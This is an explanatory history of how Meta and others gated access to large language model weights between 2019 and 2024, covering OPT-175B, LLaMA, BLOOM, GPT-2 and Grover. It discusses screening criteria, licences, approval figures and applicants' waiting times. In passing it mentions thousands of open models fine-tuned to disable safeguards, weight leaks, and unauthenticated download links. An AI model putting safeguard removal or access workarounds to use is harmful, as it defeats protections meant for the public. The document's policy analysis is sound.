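# Researcher application forms for large language model weights, 2022 to 2024

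## Model weights, and why access to them was put behind a form

Between 2022 and 2024, several developers of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, required outside researchers to apply before downloading their models. Researchers filled in a form explaining who they were and what they wanted the model for, and the developer decided whether to give them the files. Meta ran the best-known of these procedures, for OPT-175B in May 2022 and for LLaMA in February 2023. For Llama 2, in July 2023, Meta kept a form but mostly stopped judging the research, and usually approved applications within minutes or hours.

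### What a download hands over

These files hold the model's weights. Weights are numerical values that a model learns from a great many examples and that determine how it turns an input into an output, according to a July 2024 report by the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency. OPT-175B has 175 billion weights, which take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, the precision Meta used in training.

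Training a model to produce its weights is the expensive part. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, trained OPT-175B on 992 Nvidia A100 processors. Running the finished model took only 16 of the older V100 processors, according to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022). Anyone who has the weights avoids the cost of training, although most university groups did not have even 16 V100s to spare.

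Most people who use a language model never have access to its weights. They type into a web page, or their software sends text to an application programming interface (API), and the company's servers send text back. The company can monitor what each user does, filter requests, slow a user down, close accounts, and fix faults in the model for everyone at once. Someone who downloads the weights runs the model on their own or rented machines, and the developer can't see what they do with it.

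This independence is the main reason researchers want the weights. A hospital can test a model on patient records without sending them to a technology company. A linguist can fine-tune the model (train it further on new data) for a language its developer ignored. Anyone with the weights can also compress the model, merge it with another one or study its internal calculations. But they can also remove its safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

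The developer also cannot take the file back. A hosting site can delete its copy, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such removals stop many casual users. But a determined person can look for a copy that someone else has saved or reposted. The developer can also publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

The form exists mainly because a developer who wants to check anything about a user has to do it before the download.

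The form's basic weakness is that it controls only the first copy of the weights. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes gating as a process in which a group of people decides who gets access, to block high-risk or out-of-scope uses. Developers can gate an API, where they can later revoke access, or a download. For downloads, Solaiman considers gating unreliable as a technical mechanism, because researchers share things within their own circles and the developer cannot monitor this. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022, 12 days after its developer first offered the model on its own servers. LLaMA's weights later leaked a week after Meta announced the model. Solaiman still considers gating a guardrail of some value, on the grounds that an imperfect barrier is still a barrier. That seems right for casual misuse, but much less so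 for a determined group, which needs only one careless or sympathetic researcher to get a copy.

The licence is the contract that sets out what a user may do with the weights. OPT-175B and the first LLaMA came with a research licence, which ruled out commercial use, while Llama 2 and its successors came with a community licence, which allows most commercial use. Manual screening means that a staff member reads and decides on each application. A gated repository is a model page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, whose files open only after the publisher approves the user. A developer can use any of these without the others, but the choice matters because a licence without screening relies on users keeping their word, and the NTIA warned that use restrictions in AI licences can be hard to enforce.

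### What researchers could get in early 2022

At the start of 2022, an outside researcher who wanted to study one of the largest language models could download very little. DeepMind kept its Gopher model in-house. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (roughly, weights), through an API. Zhang and colleagues argued that such restrictions had held back work on known faults such as bias and toxic output, because researchers could not study how and why the models worked.

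The Meta team listed some exceptions. EleutherAI, a decentralised research collective, had released models of up to 20 billion parameters, and the software company Salesforce had also released some. Meta had released ordinary "dense" models of up to 13 billion parameters and "sparse" ones, which use only part of their weights on any given input, of up to 1.1 trillion. But nobody outside a few laboratories could inspect a dense model on the scale of GPT-3. Solaiman charted releases from 2018 to 2022 and found the same split by size. Language models under six billion parameters tended to be open, while the more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed.

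Meta's own experiments illustrate how little a researcher can find out through an API. Zhang and colleagues compared OPT-175B with Davinci, the large GPT-3 model that OpenAI sold, on a test of recognising racist and sexist statements. In one version of the test OPT-175B scored 0.759 and Davinci 0.354, on a scale where 1 is perfect. OpenAI may have added safety controls to the API that the original GPT-3 lacked, or OPT-175B may have been trained on more unmoderated social media. The team could only speculate, because it could not examine the system behind the API. It also could not reproduce OpenAI's published GPT-3 results through the API on a reading-comprehension test called MultiRC, and suspected a difference in testing methods.

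### What the form was supposed to achieve

Meta announced OPT-175B on 3 May 2022 with aims that were in tension. It wanted many more people to study a model of this size, but it also wanted to prevent misuse and, at least for the time being, commercial use. The technical paper called the technology "premature for commercial deployment", a line that BINUS's *Meta's Challenge to OpenAI* (2022) quotes alongside remarks by Joelle Pineau of Meta AI. Pineau wanted scrutiny of the model's faults to come from "community researchers, not inside closed research labs", and acknowledged that people within Meta were keen to use OPT-175B commercially.

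The ban on commercial use needed a form least of these aims, because a company with lawyers will usually respect a non-commercial licence whether or not anyone has read its application. Meta relied on the licence alone for its smaller OPT models, which ranged from 125 million to 30 billion parameters at launch and which anyone could download. The largest model had the same licence but was the only one that required a request.

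In its announcement, Meta AI said it chose the non-commercial licence partly to prevent misuse, but somebody planning a disinformation campaign would probably not be deterred much by the risk of breaching a contract. If any part of the procedure could stop such a person, it was the screening. According to Meta AI's *Applications of Meta’s OPT-175B* (2022), Meta manually checked each request for consistency and accuracy before the applicant received a download link.

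Screening in turn makes wide access harder. Staff have to judge strangers from a few lines of text, so they look for signs that are easy to verify, such as a university email address. Honest people without those signs are then hard to tell from dishonest ones. Every procedure of this kind has to balance preventing misuse against turning away legitimate researchers.

### Two experiments in 2019

OpenAI held back model weights and shared them selectively before Meta did. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model of 1.5 billion parameters, but declined to release it. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) cited the danger that people would use it to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. OpenAI instead published a much smaller version, followed by larger ones over the following months, in what it called a staged release. *Release Strategies and the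 Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and then the full model, which came out on 5 November according to *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (Synced, 2019).

Before releasing the full model, OpenAI shared it with four research organisations: Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. Each partner signed a non-commercial agreement to receive the model, got a secure interface for generating text from it, or did both. Solaiman and colleagues mention "extensive negotiation" with prospective partners. In May 2019 OpenAI put up a Google form, but it was a way for researchers to get in touch about working together, not an application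 procedure that hundreds of strangers could use.

Some AI researchers thought the delayed release was a sensible precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt, MIT Technology Review reported in 2019. OpenAI had said from the beginning that other groups could reproduce the model and that withholding it would mainly buy time. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced it. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, though the Middlebury researchers had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also cited a Cornell survey in which people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public. This evidence does not show whether the delay prevented any harm, and OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

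The closer precedent for Meta's form came from the University of Washington. In June 2019 a team there released Grover, a model that writes and detects fake news articles. The smaller versions were free to download, but researchers had to apply for the largest, Grover-Mega. The form survives as the university's *Application to download RealNews dataset*, which is now used to request the team's collection of news articles. It has fields for name, affiliation, job title and intended purpose, followed by a licence that still covers Grover-Mega. Applicants agree to use the material only for research or education, and not to make money from it or pass it to anyone else.

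Rowan Zellers, a PhD student on the Grover project, defended the model's release in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, by which time more than 30 research teams had applied for and received Grover-Mega. Zellers thought defenders needed the weights, because a detector built on a strong generator works better, and doubted that secrecy would stop a serious adversary, since the largest Grover model had cost only $35,000 to train. But Zellers was unhappy with the form, because checking every applicant took a lot of time and the team had made up the rules on its own. Another group with a more powerful model might choose completely different rules, so Zellers wanted the research community to agree on shared norms.

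The form for Grover-Mega was in use for about three months, until the team opened the model to everyone on 17 September 2019. On the code page for *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) explained that months had passed since the paper appeared, other groups had released large language models in the meantime, and they saw little harm left in a full release. A form protects a model only while people cannot get an equivalent elsewhere, and in 2019 equivalents soon became available.

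### BLOOM, with a licence and no form

On 12 July 2022, ten weeks after Meta announced OPT-175B, a research project called BigScience released BLOOM, a model of almost exactly the same size, with 176 billion parameters. More than 1,000 researchers from over 70 countries had worked on it, and they trained it on a French public supercomputer. Any individual or institution that agreed to the licence could download and use the model, according to Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022). BigScience did not ask for a list of publications or assess research plans. The practical obstacle was hardware, since the BLOOM announcement assumed that running the model locally would take eight A100 processors.

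BigScience put its precautions into the model's licence. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that the licence has 13 restrictions on use, meant to balance unrestricted access with responsible use. The terms (BigScience, 2022) let users modify the model, redistribute it and run it as a service for others, provided they hold their own users to the same restrictions. BigScience also reserved the right to restrict abusive use "remotely or otherwise", though it is hard to see how it could do that once the weights are on someone else's computer.

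Meta tried to pick trustworthy applicants for OPT-175B, while BigScience let anyone download BLOOM under a licence that prohibited certain uses. The licence does nothing to stop a user who ignores it, but BLOOM's release weakens the case for screening applicants to OPT-175B, because from July 2022 a person whom Meta had refused could download a different model of the same size. The NTIA recommends judging open weights by their marginal risk, the harm they add to what people can already do with other models and technologies. BLOOM was an imperfect substitute because it was built to write in 46 languages, whereas Meta had trained OPT-175B mostly on English text, but it would probably have been good enough for someone who wanted to generate spam.

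The table sets the two precedents and BLOOM beside the three Meta releases at the centre of this history.

| Model | Developer | Date | Who could apply | Kind of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (full size) | OpenAI | Announced February 2019, public 5 November 2019 | No general application; four research partners had early access | Negotiated agreements |
| Grover-Mega | University of Washington team | June 2019, form dropped 17 September 2019 | Researchers | Manual check by the team |
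| OPT-175B | Meta | 3 May 2022 | Academics; people in government, civil society and industry research laboratories | Manual screening |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 12 July 2022 | No application; anyone who accepted the licence | None |
| LLaMA | Meta | 24 February 2023 | Same groups as for OPT-175B | Case by case |
| Llama 2 | Meta | 18 July 2023 | Anyone who accepted the community licence | Near-automatic approval |

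## OPT-175B in 2022: who was given priority and how requests were screened

Meta published the eligibility rules for OPT-175B with the model on 3 May 2022, but did not explain how it ranked applicants until 26 July, by which time more than 4,500 had asked for access. The ranking did not quite match the eligibility rules, and some people Meta had invited to apply had no obvious way to get priority.

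### Who could apply

Zhang and colleagues promised full research access on request to academic researchers, to people affiliated with organisations in government, civil society and academia, and to people in industry research laboratories. Meta AI repeated the list in its launch announcement. Neither text mentioned a doctorate, a publication record or a particular field. Under the stated criteria, a master's student or a policy officer at a charity qualified, but an independent researcher or an engineer at a company with no research laboratory did not.

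Zhang and colleagues said that sharing the weights would give researchers direct access for studying harms and spare other groups the energy of training their own models. They estimated that training OPT-175B emitted 75 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, compared with a published estimate of 500 tonnes for GPT-3. They limited access to researchers so that people would measure the model's limitations before anyone sold products built on it.

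The team tested OPT-175B by having it continue 10,000 text openings from a standard toxicity test, 25 times each. It was more likely to produce toxic text than OpenAI's Davinci or Google's PaLM, and the team wrote that prompts designed to provoke such text are "trivial to find". The team knew of methods for reducing toxic output but left them out because its main goal was to replicate GPT-3. The weights therefore came with no safeguards, which is a fair reason for wanting to know who received them.

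The same reasoning should apply to the smaller OPT models, though, which Meta gave to anyone. The largest of them has 66 billion parameters, more than a third as many as OPT-175B, and Meta trained it on the same data. According to Weights & Biases' *Meta AI's OPT-66B Is Finally Available*, Meta released it on 23 June, seven weeks after the rest, as eight files of about 15 gigabytes each, without requiring an access request.

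Zhang and colleagues discuss their release decisions at some length but never explain why they required approval for the 175-billion-parameter model and not the 66-billion one. They even cite evidence that new abilities can appear abruptly in models far smaller than 175 billion parameters, as a reason for studying a range of sizes. They probably based the threshold more on what was already available. A 66-billion-parameter model was a moderate step up from EleutherAI's 20-billion one, whereas a downloadable equivalent of GPT-3 was new.

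### What applicants agreed to

AboutCode's *OPT-175B License 2022*, an entry in a public database of software licences, reproduces the full research licence. The licence prohibited commercial and production use, military and nuclear purposes, biometric processing, and surveillance, including research on surveillance. These bans also covered any data the model produced, so an industry laboratory could study OPT-175B but could not use its output in a product. Government staff could apply, but the ban on military purposes would have left a defence ministry with few permitted uses.

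The licence also barred access from countries under US embargo, the only explicit geographical exclusion in Meta's rules for the model. Meta could end anyone's licence at any time by sending a notice, and a breach ended it automatically. Anyone who accepted the terms on behalf of a university or company needed the legal authority to bind it, which a PhD student would not usually have.

The licence was surprisingly unclear about sharing copies. It was personal to the user, who could not transfer or sublicense it without Meta's written consent. But it also granted a right to distribute the model for non-commercial research, as long as each copy included the text of the licence and a line of attribution. The Decoder's *OPT-IML*, a news report on a later version of the model, described the terms as forbidding redistribution. A recipient could almost as easily have read them as permission to give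 the files to a colleague who had never filled in the form. Meta used the same licence for all the OPT models, and the distribution clause makes more sense for the small ones, which anyone could get anyway.

The form controlled only who received the weights directly. Under the more permissive reading of the contract, a researcher could then pass them to an unscreened colleague without breaking it.

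### The form and the order of the queue

Applicants requested access through a Google form linked from the launch announcement. The form had fields for the applicant's organisation, intended use of the model and previous related publications.

In its July post, Meta AI said it was rolling out access gradually and had "highly prioritized" applicants who met three conditions:

1. They provided links to earlier publications.
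2. Their email address matched an academic institution or an industry research laboratory.
3. They gave extensive details of the research they intended to do.

Meta joined these conditions with "and", so read literally, an applicant had to meet all of them. Meta did not explain how it treated applicants who met only two, or whether a long publication list could make up for a Gmail address.

The email address was probably the most useful part of the application to Meta, because if the download link goes to that address, an impostor needs access to a real account at the institution. Publications show that the applicant works in research and has some reputation to lose, but relying on them favours established academics over students who haven't published yet. The research plan is the easiest part to invent, but writing one takes some effort and gives a reviewer something to compare with the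 applicant's earlier work.

None of the published conditions covered where applicants would store the weights or who else could access them. This seems an odd omission, since Meta could not take the files back. A well-published professor with a detailed plan might still keep the model on a server that the whole department can log in to.

The conditions also suited some eligible groups poorly. Government and civil society organisations were eligible, but an email address at a ministry or charity matched neither an academic institution nor an industry research laboratory. People in such jobs are also less likely to have academic publications to link to. They could apply, but by Meta's own description they would not have had priority. The conditions were even harder to meet for people with no institution.

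Formally, priority affected only the order in which applicants received access. Meta wrote of "initial access" and said it intended to expand access methodically to the wider research community, so low-priority applicants were supposed to wait their turn. But Meta does not seem ever to have announced that it had worked through the rest of the queue, and any applicant whose turn never came was no better off than one Meta had refused.

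Neither the paper nor the launch announcement had listed the three conditions. Someone who applied in May could have guessed from the form's fields that publications and a research plan counted, but would not have known how much they counted or that using a personal email address would hurt the application.

Meta was more open about this with its next large model, BlenderBot 3, a chatbot released in three sizes in August 2022. The project's page, ParlAI's *BlenderBot 3*, offers the versions with 3 billion and 30 billion parameters for direct download and the 175-billion version by request. According to Analytics India Magazine's *BlenderBot*, the request form asked for the applicant's organisation and intended use, and told people to use a .edu address if they had one. The magazine inferred that Meta would favour applicants who did. Nearly all .edu addresses belong to American institutions,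 so the instruction was narrower than the OPT-175B condition, which any university's address could satisfy.

### The manual check

A member of staff then checked each request for what Meta AI called consistency and accuracy, without explaining either word.

To check consistency, reviewers presumably compared the parts of the form with one another, for example to see whether the name on the publications belonged to someone at the university in the email address. To check accuracy, they would have had to look outside the form, perhaps at a staff page or the papers themselves. Both checks verify identity, and Meta did not say that its reviewers also judged whether a project was worthwhile or dangerous. Meta went a little further on the BlenderBot 3 form, where it promised to tell applicants whether it had approved their use case. A reviewer who read an OPT-175B research plan could hardly have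 ignored a proposal to build surveillance software, but Meta published no standard for rejecting a plan.

Meta also did not say who reviewed the requests, how many reviewers there were or how long they spent on each request. It did not describe any appeal process or outside oversight, although a proposal for an independent review board was circulating in 2022.

The post also does not make clear how many requests the reviewers had read by July. It could mean that they had checked all 4,500, in which case most of the applicants without access had either failed the check or passed it and were still waiting. It could equally mean that the reviewers checked each request before sending a link, and that thousands of forms were still unread.

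### What the link led to

Successful applicants received a link to the weights, which came in 992 pieces. Alpa, a project that makes software for running very large models, published a guide telling its users to download all the pieces, check each for errors and merge them into one file. Merging needed about 700 gigabytes of working memory, and running the model required at least 350 gigabytes of memory on graphics processors. Alpa suggested renting four large Amazon servers with eight graphics processors each.

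Meta's published conditions did not require applicants to have hardware that could run OPT-175B. Some people who got a download link may never have run the model, so the number of grants is not a count of research projects that used it.

### Meta's figures for the first twelve weeks

Meta AI reported that more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had requested access by 26 July 2022, and that it had granted access to 668 entities in 49 countries. These included about 300 universities and 80 industry research laboratories.

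In the 84 days between 3 May and 26 July, Meta received about 54 requests a day and gave access to about 8 entities a day. Approvals may have been faster, because The Decoder dates the model's release to late May. If Meta sent out the first links only then, it approved closer to 11 a day. Requests probably did not arrive evenly either, since most announcements draw the most interest in the first days.

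If that average held, Meta would have needed until about November 2023 to give access to everyone else who had already applied, even with no new applicants. Reading the forms should have taken far less time. At ten minutes each, 4,500 forms would take 750 hours, or about twelve weeks for one and a half full-time staff. Ten minutes is a guess, but the true figure would have to be much higher before the task became too big for a company of Meta's size. It could still have been too big for a small research team screening forms alongside its own work.

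Dividing 668 by 4,500 gives about 15%, but this is not the acceptance rate because the two figures use different units. Meta counted requests from "individuals and institutions" but approvals by "entities", and did not define either term. If ten people at one university applied separately and Meta approved them all, that could be ten requests and one entity. If each entity stood for three approved requests on average, Meta would have granted about 2,000 requests, or 45% of the total.

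The 15% figure is also based on counting every applicant without access as refused. Meta described a gradual rollout, so many of them must still have been waiting, and an acceptance rate should include only requests that Meta had decided. Both problems lower the figure, so Meta probably approved more than 15% of the requests it decided, perhaps much more, but the published numbers do not allow an estimate.

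The 668 recipients included 300 universities and 80 industry laboratories, which leaves about 290 (43%) in neither category. Meta did not say who they were. They may include public research institutes, hospitals, government bodies and charities, and some may be individuals, if Meta counted people as entities. The group is large enough to suggest that the procedure did not serve only universities and big companies.

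The figure of 49 countries is also hard to use without a breakdown by country. Recipients could have been spread fairly evenly, or there could have been 500 in the United States and a few in each of the other 48.

Meta did not publish the number of requests it refused, its reasons for any refusals, a list of the countries, or how long applicants waited. The July 2022 totals seem to be the only ones published, and they cover the first twelve weeks of a procedure that was still drawing inquiries a year later.

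### What people wanted the model for

Meta named eleven kinds of work that applicants had proposed. Five were scientific: answering scientific questions, designing proteins, proving lemmas and theorems in mathematical logic, finding ideas for practical quantum physics, and generating quantum "games" (a type of interactive proof). Three were closer to computing and language: developing new compression algorithms, translating languages with little training data, and using language to interpret models that handle other kinds of data. The other three were making predictions from clinical records, moderating online platforms, and analyzing bias in survey interviews.

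Most of these projects apply a language model, and very few study its flaws, which was the purpose Zhang and colleagues gave for restricting access to researchers. Even the bias project, as Meta described it, may have been about bias in surveys rather than in OPT-175B.

Meta's list described requests without saying which ones it had approved. A company choosing examples for a blog post will also tend to pick protein design over more routine work such as measuring toxic output. Still, if the list is at all typical, many applicants just wanted a free model of GPT-3's size to work with. Asking for a detailed research plan did not necessarily steer them towards safety research.

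### After July 2022

Few applicants described the procedure publicly. Two did so in the issue tracker for metaseq, Meta's GitHub repository for the OPT models. In the first post, dated 7 April 2023, a user asked for technical help with OPT-175B weights they had downloaded from a link they received after filling in the Google form. The user did not say how long the link took to arrive.

The other account is a complaint posted on GitHub on 15 June 2023. An applicant with a Nanjing University email address, which met Meta's condition for an academic institution, wrote that they had submitted the form more than a week earlier and had received no acknowledgement. A week is not long for a procedure that relied on people reading forms, and one case cannot show whether Meta treated Chinese universities differently. LLaMA had been out for almost four months by then, and Meta may have stopped reading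 OPT-175B requests. The complaint was still open in May 2024.

In December 2022 Meta released OPT-IML, a version of OPT further trained to follow instructions. The Decoder reported that the 30-billion-parameter model was free to download and that Meta intended to offer the 175-billion-parameter model by request again, through a form on GitHub.

There appears to have been no announcement that the OPT-175B form had closed. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists the metaseq repository as last changed on 27 April 2024 and now archived, which means nobody can post new questions there on GitHub. The repository had 154 open issues.

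People who only wanted to see what OPT-175B would write did not need the form. Alpa ran a public website, *Free, Unlimited OPT-175B Text Generation*, where anyone could generate text, including abusive text, without giving Meta any information. The site warned that it had no safety measures and might produce something offensive. Meta's repository linked to Alpa's guide for running the model. Researchers still had reason to apply, because visitors to the website could not retrain the model or inspect its weights.

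The weights also became available without a request. A user called Neko-Institute-of-Science converted them to another file format on a home machine and uploaded them to Hugging Face, apparently by the autumn of 2023. The uploader does not explain on the page, *OPT 175B NumPy*, how they got the originals, but asks readers to consult Meta's licence. The files include a copy of the licence, as its distribution clause required.

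## LLaMA in 2023: the form, the wait and the download link

Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. Researchers again had to request the weights through a form. Meta kept the eligibility rules it had written for OPT-175B, but it does not seem to have published how it ranked applicants this time or how many it approved. Most of the evidence about the procedure comes from people who asked for help on GitHub.

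### Who could apply, and for which models

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) invited the same groups to apply as for OPT-175B: academics, people in government and civil society, and industry research laboratories. BigDATAwire's *Meta Releases LLaMA Foundation Language Models to Researchers* (2023) repeated the list three days later and quoted Mark Zuckerberg's promise to make the model available to "the AI research community".

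Meta would grant access "on a case-by-case basis", but applicants could not tell from this phrase what the decision would depend on. For OPT-175B, Meta AI had eventually disclosed in a 2022 post that it favoured people with publications, an institutional email address and a detailed research plan. There seems to be no such list for LLaMA. Applicants had to guess the criteria unless they had read the 2022 post and assumed that the same ones applied.

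Meta required approval for all four LLaMA models, including the one with 7 billion parameters, whereas it had required approval only for the largest OPT model.

Meta probably put even the smaller LLaMA models behind a form because size was no longer a good guide to ability. Guillaume Lample, one of LLaMA's developers, wrote in a launch post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *New Facebook/Meta LLMs* (2023) that the 13-billion-parameter model outperformed both GPT-3 and OPT-175B on most benchmarks. OPT-175B, which Meta had restricted in 2022, was more than ten times larger. This is a weaker reason to restrict the 7-billion model, and Meta did not explain its choice in the announcement. On launch day a GitHub user asked Meta to release the weaker models without a form, as it had done with OPT.

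Small models also meant many more potential applicants. According to the code page for *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the smallest model needed one graphics processor and the largest needed eight, whereas OPT-175B had needed 16. A doctoral student with a single good graphics card could do real work with LLaMA but had little reason to apply for OPT-175B.

The launch publicity did not make it very clear that there was a form. Lample's post described the weights as "open and available". Marginal Revolution, an economics blog, more accurately told researchers in its headline above the post that they could apply for access. By 27 February one GitHub user had concluded that Meta had released no weights, and asked what use the code was without them.

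### The form

Touvron and colleagues sent readers to a Google form and told them they would receive download links once Meta approved their request. Nobody seems to have preserved the form's full list of questions.

A Hugging Face page, *LLaMA is a model reserved for research*, appears to preserve the form's introduction. It invites people to fill out the form and continues, "we'll review and let you know if your use case is approved". The page seems to be a test by somebody outside Meta, so the wording may not be exactly Meta's. But its close resemblance to the promise on the BlenderBot 3 form six months earlier makes it more credible. If it is genuine, applicants had to describe how they wanted to use the model, and reviewers were supposed to judge that as well as the applicant's identity.

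In the same introduction, Meta assured applicants that it would use the information only to assess eligibility. But the day after the launch, one user complained that the whole exercise was a way to collect researchers' data.

A Japanese applicant whom Meta approved wrote a guide for others. The applicant thought the email address mattered more than any other answer on the form, and advised anyone with a university address to use it. This is one person's impression, and applicants do not see how reviewers weigh their answers, but it agrees with what Meta had disclosed about OPT-175B.

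A few approved applicants revealed their affiliations when they asked for technical help. One had an address at Johns Hopkins University, which fits the published criteria. Another had an address at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government institution. A government address had not clearly earned priority for OPT-175B, so this approval suggests that the reviewers were at least somewhat flexible. Los Alamos is also best known for designing nuclear weapons, and LLaMA's licence forbids use for nuclear technology. The reviewers either considered the applicant's own project or approved the application on the laboratory's reputation alone.

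Applicants do not seem to have needed technical skill to be approved. On 4 March a user who had received the email wrote that they had limited knowledge, thought they needed a Linux terminal and only had a PC. In late May another user with a link tried to run the model on a cheap Lenovo laptop with a two-core processor. As with OPT-175B, approved applicants could not necessarily run the model.

### The research licence

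Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT* allowed users to copy, modify and distribute the software solely for non-commercial research. It had the same main prohibitions as the OPT-175B licence, and Meta could likewise end it at any time.

The licence again excludes people in sanctioned countries, and it forbids users to disguise their location with a proxy. Users must also compensate Meta for losses and legal fees if somebody brings a claim over their use of the model, and must let Meta control the defence if it wishes. That is a heavy personal commitment for a student, and some public universities have no legal power to make it. The licence does not indicate that Meta would waive the clause for them.

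The licence does not require users to store the weights securely, limit who in their group can reach them, or delete their copies when the licence ends, although they then lose the right to use them. It also does not require users to tell Meta what they found, so the contract gave Meta no regular way to check whether an approved project had happened.

The licence also kept the OPT-175B licence's ambiguity about sharing copies, and people who had fine-tuned LLaMA did not know what they could share. On 22 March, one of them asked Meta on GitHub what its requirements were for sharing fine-tuned weights non-commercially.

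Many users were unsure which licence applied. Meta had published the code under the GNU General Public License, a common open-source licence that permits commercial use, and the weights under the research licence. On launch day a user wrote that they were confused, quoting one statement that Meta was releasing the models under the open-source licence and another that the licence was non-commercial. A month later a contributor proposed adding the terms for the weights to the repository because so many people were mixing up the two licences.

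Companies also used the issue tracker. In early April, an investment management firm asked whom it could contact about bringing the weights in-house, and a data scientist at a health insurer asked for permission to build a commercial service on a model derived from LLaMA. Neither had an obvious way to get this through the form. Meta had invited industry research laboratories to apply, but commercial use required a different licence, which Meta had not offered.

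### From the email to the files

Approved applicants received an email containing a signed web address. A signed address includes a code that the server uses to check that its owner issued the address, and normally an expiry time. Applicants were supposed to paste the address into a short program from Meta, in a blank marked "presigned url from email", rather than open it in a browser. They then chose which models to download and where to put them.

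The address contained an asterisk, which the program replaced with the name of each file in turn. It first fetched the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the model reads, and then the weights. The weights came as one file for the 7-billion-parameter model, two for the 13-billion, four for the 33-billion and eight for the 65-billion. Finally, the program checked each file against a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, to detect a damaged or incomplete download.

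The program did not require a name or password, so the server could not distinguish the approved researcher from anyone else who had the download address while it was valid. On 3 April, a GitHub user asked whether somebody could provide an address.

The email gave applicants seven days to download the files. The Japanese guide puts the full set at about 220 gigabytes, so downloading all four models in that time required an average speed of about 3 megabits per second, which most universities could easily manage. A more common difficulty was probably not knowing when the week would start. At the end of June, one approved applicant asked for an extension because they were still arranging computers to download and run the model.

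The program failed on Macs with the version of the shell that Apple supplied, and on Windows it needed software that many people had not installed. Such faults are common in research code, but dealing with them took up part of the seven days.

### What the issue tracker can show

An archive of the repository's GitHub issues is the main source on waiting times. Meta had set up the tracker for bug reports, but applicants used it because they had no better place to ask. The Los Alamos applicant apologised for posting there, saying they were "uncertain as to how else I could notify you".

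The archive has only the opening post of each thread, so it does not show whether Meta's staff replied or whether a missing email later arrived. It also lacks usernames and many of the error messages that people pasted in, and gaps in the numbering show that some threads are missing. Most writers did not say when they had applied, so the date of a post usually gives only a minimum for the wait, or no figure at all.

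The people who posted were not typical applicants either. Somebody who got a link within two days and downloaded everything without trouble had no reason to write, and somebody who never heard back may have given up without returning to the code page. From late February to the end of June 2023, about a dozen posts mention an unanswered application and more than a dozen describe a failed download link. These posts are good examples of what could happen, but they are not a sound basis for calculating an average or inferring that failed links were as common as unanswered forms.

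### How long people waited

On 27 February, three days after the announcement, a user asked whether anyone had applied successfully and how long it would take. On 1 March two more users asked about their applications. One had applied "a couple of days ago" and asked whether Meta had approved anyone.

The first links seem to have gone out that evening, US time. At 04:21 UTC on 2 March, a user reported that Meta had approved them but that no weights had arrived in their download folder. Over the next 17 hours, at least a dozen posts came from people who had a link or were already running the model, while no earlier post clearly did. These people had probably all applied through the form, since a link to the leaked copy did not appear in the tracker until later that day. People who reported having the weights after that may have got them without applying.

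The fastest applicants therefore waited less than six days, including a weekend. Meta seems to have sent links faster than it did for OPT-175B, when the first ones may have taken about three weeks.

Two other users were still waiting for the email on 7 and 8 March. On 28 March, 32 days after the announcement, a contributor proposed a code change that would add random errors to LLaMA's output to test whether the model recovers from its own mistakes or drifts further off course. The release was supposed to encourage roughly this kind of research, but the contributor could not run the experiment they had written because Meta had not yet processed their application.

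Three applicants complained on consecutive days in late April. One had submitted the form more than a week earlier, and another had filled it in and received nothing. The third had asked for the tokenizer a couple of times without a response, and wondered whether there was "a hold or block on any new requests".

On 3 June somebody posted a message identical to the second of those complaints, from 26 April. The archive does not identify the writers, but two strangers are unlikely to have written the same two sentences. If one person wrote both, they had waited at least 38 days.

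On 16 June, a user wrote that they had received a working link in May but had heard nothing since filling in the form again the previous week. They asked if anyone else had recently received a link. An applicant for OPT-175B had complained about that model's form a day earlier, so Meta may have been neglecting both queues, though two posts are weak evidence.

None of the posts from these months mentions a rejection. Meta may have sent rejections to people who didn't post about them, but the posts suggest that many applicants got no answer. If the form's introduction is genuine, Meta promised to let people know if it approved their use case, which, read literally, does not cover refusals. An applicant who heard nothing could not tell whether Meta had refused them, had not reached their form yet, or had sent an email that went to spam.

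This continued long after Meta had moved on to newer models. On 4 January 2025 a researcher wrote that they had applied for the first LLaMA two weeks earlier, had received no response and had just applied again. They asked if Meta had turned them down or put them on a waiting list. The form was still online after the procedure Meta created it for had ended, and perhaps nobody was reading the applications.

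### Signs that Meta approved people in batches

In late May, two users posted that their link had arrived on 24 May, and a third gave the date as 25 May. The closeness of these dates suggests that Meta sent links in batches rather than every day. Four posts from June and July similarly point to a batch on 21 June.

The rest of the archive fits this pattern reasonably well. The table shows posts from people with a recently issued link next to posts from people still waiting.

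| Period in 2023 | Recently issued links | Unanswered applications |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February to 1 March | None | 27 February, 1 March (two) |
| 2 to 9 March | Many, from 2 March | 7 and 8 March |
| 10 March to 17 April | None clearly reported | 28 March |
| 18 to 28 April | Several, the first dated 18 April | 25, 26 and 27 April |
| 29 April to 23 May | None | None |
| 24 to 30 May | Several, dated 24 or 25 May | None |
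| 31 May to 20 June | None | 3 and 16 June |
| 21 to 28 June | Several, from 21 June | None |

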